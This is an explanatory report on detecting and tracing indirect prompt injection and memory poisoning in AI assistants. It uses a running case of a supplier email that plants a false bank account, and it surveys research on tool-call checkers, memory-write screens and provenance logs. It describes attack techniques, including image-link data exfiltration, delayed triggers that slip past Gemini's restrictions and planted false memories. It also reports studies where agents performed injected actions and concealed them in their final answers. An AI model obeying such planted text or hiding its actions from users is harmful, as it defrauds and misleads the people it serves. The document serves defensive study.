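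Three layers of protection failed. Microsoft's input classifier did not flag the email. The output filter, which removes outside links from answers, left the attacker's address in place. The content security policy, which lists the domains from which the chat window may load images, allowed the request. According to Reddy and Gujral, each layer would have stopped a cruder version of the attack.

The sequence implies what a monitor could have recorded at each point:

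| Observation point | Possible record |
|---|---|
| User message | An ordinary question about work |
| Retrieved content | An email from an outside sender, retrieved together with internal material, and the classifier's score for it |
| Model output | An image address containing internal data |
| Tool call | No call to send anything, because the chat window made the request |
| Network traffic | An image request that the security policy permitted, made as soon as the answer appeared |
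| Memory | Nothing, since the attack did not depend on stored notes |
| Audit log | Copilot's use of the email and the internal material for the same answer, if the log lists sources |

The model output is the best evidence in this attack. An image address should never contain part of a confidential file, so a filter could have flagged it without any information about the email. A monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed the attack.

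Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June and reported no known use of the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists Microsoft's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing some links and images from outside content and, reportedly, adding an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts.

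Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considers EchoLeak one more case of a familiar problem, which he expects wherever an assistant has private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Later cases support him. ShadowLeak, another 2025 flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the outgoing request came from the vendor's servers, so the logs of the company's own browsers and devices could not have contained any trace of it.

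Copilot had another serious leak a year after EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of flaws that the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise version, which could expose emails, login codes, meeting details and private company files. The attack needed one click on a link. The Next Web reports that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, which ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag, and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

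### Comparing a tool call with the request

When an agent acts through tools, a monitor can hold each proposed call and check whether it serves the user's request. *The Task Shield* (2024) describes an early version of this check. Microsoft now offers a version called Task Adherence as a preview feature of its Azure cloud service.

Suppose Dana's company has connected Task Adherence to her assistant, and the assistant has just obeyed the hidden passage. Microsoft's *Task Adherence* documentation specifies what the service receives and returns, so the check would go roughly like this:

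| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Dana's request | "Summarise this email from the supplier." |
| Proposed call | Send an email to an outside address, with the latest invoices attached |
| What the checker receives | The name and description of each tool; the conversation, including Dana's request and the text of the supplier's email; the proposed call with its recipient and attachments |
| Verdict | Risk detected. The agent plans to send invoices to an outside address, but the user asked only for a summary. |

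The verdict is a true-or-false flag, with a short reason if the flag is true. It doesn't stop the email by itself. Microsoft leaves it to the developer's software to log the problem, block the call or ask a person for approval.

Most of Microsoft's examples involve ordinary mistakes. An employee asks how much annual leave she has left, and the agent starts to book some. A customer asks how much data he has used, and the agent tries to change his plan. The check compares an action with a request, so it can catch mistakes and attacks in the same way. An alarm therefore isn't good evidence of an attack, and a security team would need to look at the retrieved content to find the cause.

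Some requests are ambiguous. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks the assistant to write an email to a client, and the assistant prepares to send it. Task Adherence flags this as "potentially premature". That seems sensible, but a user who meant "write and send" would find it annoying.

The service returns an error for input longer than 100,000 characters, so a developer has to shorten the record of a long session and may cut the part that explains an action. Microsoft has tested the feature only in English.

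Giving the checker the whole conversation also exposes it to the attacker's instructions, because the conversation includes the supplier's email. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested models that judge tool calls and found that most recognised unsafe calls when a malicious user had asked for them, but did much worse when an injection had caused them. Many also flagged harmless calls when the history contained an injection. A checker of this kind might therefore stop Dana's assistant from filing the email as she had asked, even if the assistant had ignored the hidden passage.

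### How often these checks are wrong

Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates, but researchers have measured how well similar checks perform. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, to judge each tool call before it runs. The training examples came in groups of agent runs that were identical up to a risky step. In one run the agent then did something unsafe, in another it refused, and in a third it noticed the risk and finished the task safely. The researchers also added harmless tasks that used the same tools, so that the model would not learn to treat, say, every outgoing email as dangerous.

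On labelled test cases, StepGuard flagged 21.6% of the safe ones and missed 13.6% of the unsafe ones. Two other checkers made mostly one kind of error. AgentDoG, a model made for the same purpose, missed 1.2% of unsafe cases but flagged 73.5% of safe ones. Qwen3-4B, a general model the same size as StepGuard, flagged 1.1% of safe cases but missed 77.8% of unsafe ones. TS-Guard was more balanced than those two, flagging 5.6% of safe cases and missing 25.3% of unsafe ones.

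A false-positive rate of 21.6% would be impractical for an agent that makes dozens of calls a day, but StepGuard disrupted ordinary work far less than that in live trials. Zheng and colleagues tested it on an agent with two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. On average across the two, the attack success rate fell by 77.3% compared with the unguarded agent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The labelled cases are probably harder than most everyday calls, since StepGuard's accuracy on single calls ranged from 73.8% to 95.7% depending on the test set.

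The two benchmarks themselves gave quite different results:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded with StepGuard (%) | Ordinary tasks completed with StepGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.2 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn | 9.3 | 66.7 |

A version of StepGuard trained by a more standard method allowed 0.3 percentage points fewer attacks on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the agent completed 5.4 points fewer tasks on AgentDojo and 6.7 fewer on AgentDyn. A third benchmark, AgentHarm, tests how agents respond to users who make harmful requests. There, StepGuard reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, a loss few companies would accept.

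### When the right action isn't in the request

In AgentDojo, it is unusually easy to tell whether a call belongs to the task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to pay a particular bill. A checker could work out before the agent starts that it has to read the bill and send the money. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, so a defence can score well by rejecting everything outside the original plan, including steps that would be necessary in real work.

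Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test this. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps. Each task requires the assistant to replan and includes at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a note on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. The researchers tested ten defences of various kinds, most of which had done well on older benchmarks. Almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

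One of the ten, Tool Filter, decides from the user's request which tools the agent will need and removes the rest. In a later test on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, *ActGuard* (2026) found that Tool Filter cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 5.9%. But the filter also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 46.7% to 6.7%, so some of the apparent security came from the agent being able to do very little.

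ActGuard's own system checks each action before it runs, as StepGuard does. On AgentDojo, only 0.42% of attacks succeeded against it, and the agent completed 59.9% of its tasks under attack, the highest share of any defence compared. This is a good result, but AgentDojo is the benchmark on which a predictable plan helps most.

The wording of a request matters for the same reason. If Dana tells the assistant to "deal with this" instead of asking for a summary, the assistant may need to reply, attach a document or update a record, and such a vague request gives the checker little to compare these actions with.

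### Harmful actions that resemble the task

An attacker can also choose an action close to what the user wanted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition whose organisers designed the harmful actions this way. In one scenario, the user asks for a list of urgent emails, and the injection makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. In another, the user asks the agent to post a five-star product review, and it posts a one-star review while telling the user that all went well.

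A checker might catch the second case by comparing the rating in the call with the rating in the request. The first is harder to catch because an agent sorting mail may reasonably mark messages as read, so the checker would have to work out that this message was important. The competition did not test any checkers, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off their usual filters, so its results do not show how many such actions a monitor would miss.

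It did measure how often a harmful action could escape the user's notice. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack. In some scenarios, the language model also judged whether the answer gave the user a false explanation. Participants got every model to perform a harmful action and conceal it at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

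Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer also passed the test in about 53% of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 performed the harmful action, its final answer passed about 24% of the time. A failed test does not necessarily mean that the user received a warning, because an answer could also fail for being only partly convincing.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve against the same models, because participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The models are no longer the newest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

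### Actions that the final answer leaves out

The record of tool calls includes an action even when the final answer conceals it. Many products let users open that record, but Dziemian and colleagues think it is too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. A user who relies on the final answer sees only the model's summary of its work, which may omit some calls.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how much this matters when a checker is already in place. They ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task on AgentDojo, with and without Task Shield. A language model then judged whether the final answer revealed the injected action. The results for a standard attack were:

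| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Task Shield (%) | Attacks that succeeded with it (%) | Succeeded with it and went unmentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Task Shield helped with every model, though much more with some than with others. But users would have had little chance of noticing the attacks it missed. With Gemini, the answer left out the injected action in about 94% of successful attacks, compared with 83% without a checker. A company that uses such a check should not rely on its staff to catch the remaining attacks. To find them later, it needs to keep a record of the assistant's tool calls as well as its answers.

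### Slanted answers

The supplier could instead have used the hidden passage to tell the assistant to leave the late delivery out of the summary. Dana would receive a short, polite and accurate account of the rest of the email, with nothing in it for an output filter to catch. Task Adherence is supposed to flag responses that don't match the user's request, but this response is a summary, as she asked. To detect this attack, a monitor would have to compare the summary with the email and determine that the omission mattered. Dana could make the same comparison, but she would have to read the email, and she asked for a summary to avoid doing that.

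*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections that interfere with compliance documents written by a model, including attacks that suppress some of the content. Averaged over all types of attack, the success rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% for Mistral-7B, all small open models. It was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. Suppression worked on Claude Sonnet 5 only 5% of the time. A company can therefore reduce the problem a great deal by choosing a better model. But these figures measure how often the injections worked, not whether a monitor would have detected the altered documents.

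## Can a false or malicious memory be caught as it is written?

The passage hidden in the supplier's email contained a request for invoices and an instruction for Dana's assistant to remember a new bank account. If the assistant obeys, software can inspect the proposed memory entry before storing it. The email is still in the model's input then, so a monitor can compare the entry with the email.

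### What agents remember and how it gets there

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a supplier's account number. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out, so the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for paying an invoice, which the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most dangerous to poison, because it directly controls what the agent does.

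They also describe four channels through which an entry reaches memory:

1. Explicit instruction. Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as worded. The instruction should come from the user, but it may come from an email.
2. Standing policy. The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
3. Compaction. When a session ends or grows too long, the agent condenses it into a summary and stores that. The summary mixes what the user said with what the documents said, often without noting which was which.
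4. Experience turned into procedure. After completing an unfamiliar task or recovering from an error, the agent writes up the steps for next time. If a document led it to take a harmful step, that step can become part of the procedure.

A monitor can be sure of having a command to look for only when the attack uses an explicit instruction. In the other three channels, the model chooses what to store, so the planted text can just be something that seems worth keeping. Timing can also be a problem, because some assistants leave memory to a separate program that works from the conversation afterwards. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Memory* that the malicious text is already in this program's input by the time it runs. To stop the write, a company would need a check between the program and the memory store.

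### Instructions that wait for the user

In delayed triggering, planted text tells the agent to do something later, usually when the user next replies. In November 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger found that this could defeat a safeguard in Google's assistant, now called Gemini. The safeguard stopped the assistant from opening the user's private documents in the same turn in which it had read outside text, but not in later turns. *Google Gemini* (2024), a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an email with an instruction that took effect at the user's next request, when Gemini opened a private document.

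Saving a memory is usually a tool call too, so the same weakness applies. Rehberger first showed in ChatGPT that memory was worth attacking, using attacks that involved no delay. In May 2024 he reported that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. A month later he showed that a planted memory could make the Mac app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server in every later chat. OpenAI fixed the leak that September. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024), websites could still write to memory after the fix.

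Gemini generally refused to save memories while it was processing an outside document. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), Rehberger bypassed this restriction with a document about Einstein. Gemini summarised it and offered to say more, and when the user accepted, it saved several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. The interface showed that Gemini had saved something. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of such an attack as low. The security firm SafeBreach (2026) later used delayed triggering to bypass another of Gemini's restrictions.

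The latest turn may contain only a real user saying yes, followed by a memory write. A monitor must check earlier turns to detect that the content came from a document. Rehberger recommends asking for the user's explicit confirmation before every new memory, and before any sensitive tool call once outside text has entered the conversation. That should expose most delayed writes, but almost every conversation Dana has with her assistant involves somebody's email, so she would see these prompts all day and might stop reading them.

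### Commands and ordinary facts

Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the planted text contains a recognisable pattern, such as "remember", "from now on" or an instruction tied to the user's reply. A weak-signal attack reads like an ordinary fact, company policy or record of past work, and the agent stores it because it seems useful.

Suppose the supplier's email had instead said openly, "We have moved to a new bank. Please use the account below for invoices from 1 May." An honest supplier that had changed banks might write exactly this, and a fraudster could copy the notice and alter only the account number. A detector, however good its training, couldn't tell from the wording who owns the account. Somebody has to check the account number against another source, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

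*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a memory system against false statements of this kind, such as a claim that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. The system screened every write in four stages. In a separate test, this screen had caught 83% of indirect injections while flagging only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. It refused none of the 360 false statements. These made up 1.2% of the memory, but they reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 85% to 30%. The drop was so large because a model had written three false statements to match each of the 120 test questions. Karunanidhi, whose company makes the memory system, argues that a better text screen would not have helped, because it would need to have the right answer already.

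Text screening works much better when the attacker has to get the assistant to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues studied attacks that combine a false memory with an instruction to store it. Their best document scanner was good at finding the planted text before the assistant read it, probably because there was an instruction to detect. Telling the assistant to ignore such instructions was less dependable. This stopped nearly all the memory writes on some models but let many through on others, especially when the attacker had adapted to the defence.

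### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case has two sessions:

1. The agent carries out a task that involves outside content with planted text in it. Afterwards, an LLM judge looks in the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it.
2. In a new session, the user asks something related. The judge decides whether the agent's answer or action follows the planted instruction.

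They tested two publicly available agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that wrote the instruction to memory, and "used" is the share of stored instructions that the agent later followed.

| What the planted text does | Signal | OpenClaw: stored (%) | OpenClaw: used (%) | HERMES: stored (%) | HERMES: used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
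| Tells the agent to remember something | Strong | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Tells it to do so after the user's reply | Strong | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repeats a claim so that compaction keeps it | Strong | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| States a false fact or policy | Weak | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| Describes a past success that never happened | Weak | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
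| Gets a harmful step into a new procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

OpenClaw has no score for harmful procedures because it doesn't turn experience into procedures. About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES worked from start to finish, based on multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results.

Since both agents used the same model, the gap must come from how they handle memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a false entry is present whether or not the task calls for it. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A company can prevent many of these attacks by changing its memory settings before buying a detector, but the agent will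 then remember less on its own.

OpenClaw stored 18.25% of instructions that asked for an immediate write, but 67.89% of those that delayed the write until the user replied.

### How well existing detectors did

Dash and colleagues then ran four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench. PromptArmor uses an LLM judge, in this case Llama-3.1-70B, to find and delete injected text. PIGuard is the small classifier that did well on BIPIA and badly on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison. CommandSans is another small classifier, meant to remove instructions from what an agent reads. DataFilter is a language model trained to filter out injections. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning.

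| Detector | All attacks caught (%) | Strong-signal caught (%) | Weak-signal caught (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
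| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |

No version of any detector caught even half of the weak-signal attacks. PromptArmor had the best balance, but adapting it made it slightly worse. Retraining cut CommandSans's false-positive rate from 45% to 8.67%, which is still too high for most uses. After retraining, PIGuard caught many more weak-signal attacks but also flagged 16 times as many harmless inputs.

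These percentages are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Most are consistent with a sample of about 300 attacks, 180 strong and 120 weak, rather than the full 3,240. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the test cases and was also the model behind PromptArmor, which may have made the cases easier or harder for PromptArmor to judge. The write rates come from two agents running on the same model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the agents received the planted text in a block labelled as outside data, with an instruction not to trust it, whereas a working agent would fetch the text with a tool. The detectors scanned the incoming text, so the results don't show how well a check on the proposed memory entry would work.

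### The same request in two tones

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) shows how much an attack's wording matters. Its attack, GhostWriter, targets an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations. The paper has 16 scenarios, each with a "directive" version that gives orders and a "descriptive" version that states false facts or makes polite requests. In one scenario, the directive email orders the reader to copy an outside address on all proposals. The descriptive email introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records and asks the reader to keep her informed.

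Torres and colleagues gave PromptArmor's instructions to GPT-5.4-mini, which they call ChatGPT. The model caught 85% of the directive texts and 6% of the descriptive ones, and tended to call a text an injection if it sounded authoritative. DataFilter caught none of the texts.

The 6% is much lower than the 42.50% that PromptArmor achieved on MPBench's weak-signal attacks. The judge models differed, and 16 scenarios is a small sample. The attacks may also have differed in how innocent they looked. Some of MPBench's weak-signal examples involve skipping login checks or entering a password at an unfamiliar web address. These contain warning signs that a capable judge can detect and that a polite note about a new colleague lacks.

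Agents were much less likely to exceed their normal permissions when the planted text was polite and descriptive, because they tended to treat it as optional advice. But such texts worked well enough for other purposes. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted texts, and about 60% of the attacks went on to change an agent's behaviour.

Newer models show the same pattern when they decide for themselves what to save. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, gave planted documents to six models in November 2026. Five hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saved something from 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents (12%) but from 132 of 250 plainly worded ones (53%). The sixth, the open model Llama 4 Maverick, saved something from every document. Caution about outside text also kept out true information. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine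 payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, yet it saved something from 37 of the 50 plainly worded planted documents.

### Trust scores

A write check can estimate how trustworthy an entry is instead of looking for an injection. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, built such a check for an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The hospital's staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who tries to make the agent confuse one patient with another. The check gives each proposed entry a combined score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code is safe, whether the code is relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct, and stores only entries with high scores.

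The gate used the same model as the agent, and its behaviour depended on which model that was. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed entries, including harmless ones, so the agent had no memory to poison. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned ones from the other 28. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the gate was measuring the model's confidence, which a well-phrased attack can raise. The gate failed even though it could compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, an advantage no hospital would have.

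A write check doesn't have to discard this much. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested several defences on long, harmless conversations. An LLM judge that screened each turn before the agent saved anything blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) and used 1.5% more tokens. Bhowmik found no loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. When the same model judged short stored memories at retrieval, without the turns they came from, it dropped 2.2% of them. A blind review of 50 of those decisions found a good reason for only two. The two judges had different instructions, but the results are consistent with an entry being easier to assess while its context is available. The conversations contained no attacks or business email, so these figures don't show what the write check would catch or how often it would flag a supplier's notice.

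### Judging a write by its source

If a monitor can't tell from the text whether an entry is true, it can check where the entry came from and whether that source is authorized to change this kind of information. Dash and colleagues recommend defining in advance what an agent may store. Dana's company, for example, could allow only accounts staff to change a supplier's bank details, which would stop the note however the email was worded. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, similarly argues that trusted software should record each entry's true origin, and that an entry's authority to trigger actions should depend on that record, because a poisoned memory looks harmless until the agent uses it and an attacker can reword it.

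Torres and colleagues include the source in the strictest version of their own defence, AM-Sentry. An LLM judge scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on seven points, where 1 is safest. The software rejects the entry at once if the score for potential harm is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates:

score = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (contradiction + instruction + verifiability + justification) / 4

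A memory's source counts as 1.0 if it is the user, 0.8 if it is a colleague, 0.3 if it is a client and 0 if it is an unknown outsider. The software rejects memories that score below 0.4 and sends the rest to a second judge, which checks for signs that an injection has manipulated the first judge.

Suppose the note about the supplier's account passes the test for potential harm. It scores 0 for sensitivity, because it replaces payment details, and 0.3 for its source, an average of 0.15. It averages 0.7 on the last four points. Its total is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.37, so the software rejects it. If Dana had typed the same information herself, the source would score 1.0 and the total would be 0.58, enough to reach the second judge. But a genuine notice from the supplier would also score 0.37 and would not be saved.

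This version of AM-Sentry let in about 15% of the descriptive attacks on three models and 77% on the small Llama 3.1 8B, which performed poorly on the checklist. The agents lost little usefulness in a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. However, all five published examples from that week come from inside the company, so agents in an accounts department that deals mainly with suppliers could lose more. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

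### What distrust costs

Some systems store everything and rank memories by source when the agent retrieves them. Karunanidhi's ranks each memory by a weighted sum, which in simplified form is:

rank score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source

Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text. With the default weights, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, an outside memory therefore scored 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points lower. This penalty did almost nothing, because the planted statements gained about 0.19 points from wording that was closer to the question. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which raised the penalty to 0.245. Accuracy under attack was 47.5% with the new weights, compared with 30% without the defence.

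The stronger penalty failed when the true answers came from outside. In a test with no attack, no memory containing an answer survived the ranking, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. An attacker could exploit this by getting useful information labelled as untrusted. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside memories, so that they can't dominate or disappear, but hasn't tested the idea.

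Motwani tested a less drastic rule, under which the agent may store outside information but can't act on it until the user has confirmed it. The software labels as untrusted anything the model saves after reading an outside document in the same session. It also keeps these entries separate from the user's own statements during compaction. The test covered 60 simulated sessions of office work, with planted payment accounts, billing contacts and report recipients.

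| Model | Planted items that caused a wrong action, no defence (%) | Same, with labels shown to the model (%) | Same, with the rule enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models, but a company can't count on the next version of its model to follow them. Using labels alone also caused needless questions. Without the rule that keeps trusted and untrusted entries apart, compaction merged users' answers with untrusted notes on the same subject. The merged entries became untrusted, so the more careful models asked users for the same details again.

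With the rule enforced and no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with between 89% and 100% when there was no defence. Each outside fact required one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. After that, the fact counted as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, and repeated payments to the same supplier add none. The software also deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions, so some facts were lost. Other designs can interfere much more with legitimate use. In a study by Cerruti and colleagues that Motwani cites, filtering memories by source reduced legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

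The protection also depends on the person who answers. On Llama, 5% of attacks succeeded, all because the simulated user accepted a false value. That user approved one false value in ten. When it approved half of them, 15% of attacks succeeded. The simulated user also always knew the right answer to an open question, but Dana might look up the supplier's account number in the most recent email, which is the one the attacker sent.

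## Can a poisoned memory be traced after it is stored?

Suppose nothing stops the false note about the supplier's bank account, and Dana's company discovers the problem only when the real supplier asks for its money. An investigator then has to connect the source text, the memory write, the stored entry, its retrieval in a later session and the action that followed. If evidence for any of these is missing, the investigator may suspect that the email caused the payment but can't prove it.

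### Seven weeks from email to complaint

With invented dates, the case might look like this:

| Date (2026) | Event | Record the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | The assistant reads the supplier's email to summarise it | The email, including its hidden text |
| 5 May | The assistant saves the new account number | A write event that names the email as the source |
| 5–26 May | The note stays in memory, and the assistant may copy it into other entries | The text of the note and a history of changes |
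| 26 May | Dana asks for help with a payment, and the note enters the model's input | A retrieval event that identifies the note |
| 26 May | The assistant fills in the attacker's account number, and Dana approves the payment | The tool call, with the account number |
| 23 June | The supplier complains that nobody has paid it | |

The payment comes three weeks after the email, and the complaint four weeks after that. Advanced Hunting, the tool Microsoft customers use to search their security logs, covers up to 30 days of raw data. An analyst who starts on 23 June can therefore search back to 24 May and find the payment, but not the email or the memory write. The company would need to have kept records of those two events somewhere else.

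### When reading memory leaves a record

When an agent reads memory by calling a tool, as OpenClaw does, the call appears in the log alongside the agent's other actions. When the surrounding software adds memories to the model's input, as with HERMES, the agent makes no call. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, uses the term "retrieval observability" for whether reading memory produces a logged tool call.

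Leong studied attacks in which a false rule in memory makes an agent send information to an outsider. If the outsider's address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through a logged tool, then every successful attack must include a logged memory read followed by a send, because the agent has no other way to learn the address. Leong found this sequence in all 289 successful attacks across eight sets of tests with four models. This count is weaker evidence than the logical argument, because the attacks came from only 87 different scenarios and none of the planned tests was large enough to show that exceptions occur less than 10% of the time.

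When software supplied the memory without a memory tool, the attacks still worked, but the log no longer recorded the recall. They succeeded in 33 of 40 trials on GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 on GPT-4o.

Two published families of attack fall outside the detector for this reason. In MINJA-style attacks, malicious records of past tasks enter memory during ordinary use, and the software later retrieves them as examples because they resemble the current task. In Zombie-style attacks, the software carries malicious text forward each time it assembles the agent's recent context. Leong built a version of each and ran it on GPT-4.1 with and without logged retrieval:

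| Attack | Retrieval through a logged tool: successful attacks with a logged read of the poison | Retrieval by the software: successful attacks with a logged read of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA-style | 80 of 80 | 0 of 141 |
| Zombie-style | 36 of 36 | 0 of 16 |

These attacks may still leave a trace when the agent saves to memory. In one set of 28 successful attacks with no logged recall, 24 included a logged save before the send, but so did 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the agent neither saved nor recalled through a tool, a search for either action caught none of 53 attacks.

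A company can close much of this gap by logging the software's own retrievals as separate events. Leong points out that standard conventions for monitoring agents already include event types for retrieval and memory operations.

### Why the detector failed on its own

In an earlier version of the paper, Leong recommended the recall-then-send sequence as a first filter for attacks. Leong withdrew that advice in the current version because harmless agents produce the same sequence, for example when they recall a deadline and then email the team.

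Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The detector flagged 24.7% of them when the agent could choose whether to consult memory, and 57.6% when its instructions required it to. Precision depends on these rates and on *p*, the share of sessions that contain an attack:

precision = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

With a TPR of 98%, the lower FPR and attacks in 1% of sessions, this gives:

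0.98 × 0.01 / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) = 3.85%

That is about 25 false alarms for each real one. If attacks occurred in one session in a thousand, precision would fall to 0.4%.

Checking the recipient didn't solve the problem. Leong gave agents harmless tasks that required an email to a client, vendor or auditor, so a rule against outside recipients flagged all 129 emails. A rule that required both an outside recipient and an earlier recall still flagged 58, or 45%.

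The sequence can also mislead an investigator who already knows that an attack took place. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the false rule reached the model without a recall, the agent had also recalled unrelated, harmless facts before sending. A log of tool names alone would point to the wrong memory. The investigator needs to know which entry each recall returned and what the agent put in the message. With those details, a logged recall narrows the search to a few entries, which makes it much more useful for tracing a known incident than for raising alarms.

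### Keeping the source through rewrites and merges

Once the investigator has found the entry behind the payment, its provenance should lead back to the email. A cryptographic signature is not enough for this, because it can prove only who wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since. If the assistant summarises the email and saves the summary, a valid signature correctly identifies the assistant as the author but doesn't link the summary to the email.

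Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add a record of each entry's parents, meaning the documents and older entries that were in the model's input when it wrote the new one. Every link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. Every source has a risk level, from 0 for the user's own words to 3 for outside content. A new entry takes the highest level among its strong parents:

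risk(entry) = max risk(parent), over all parents with weight > τ

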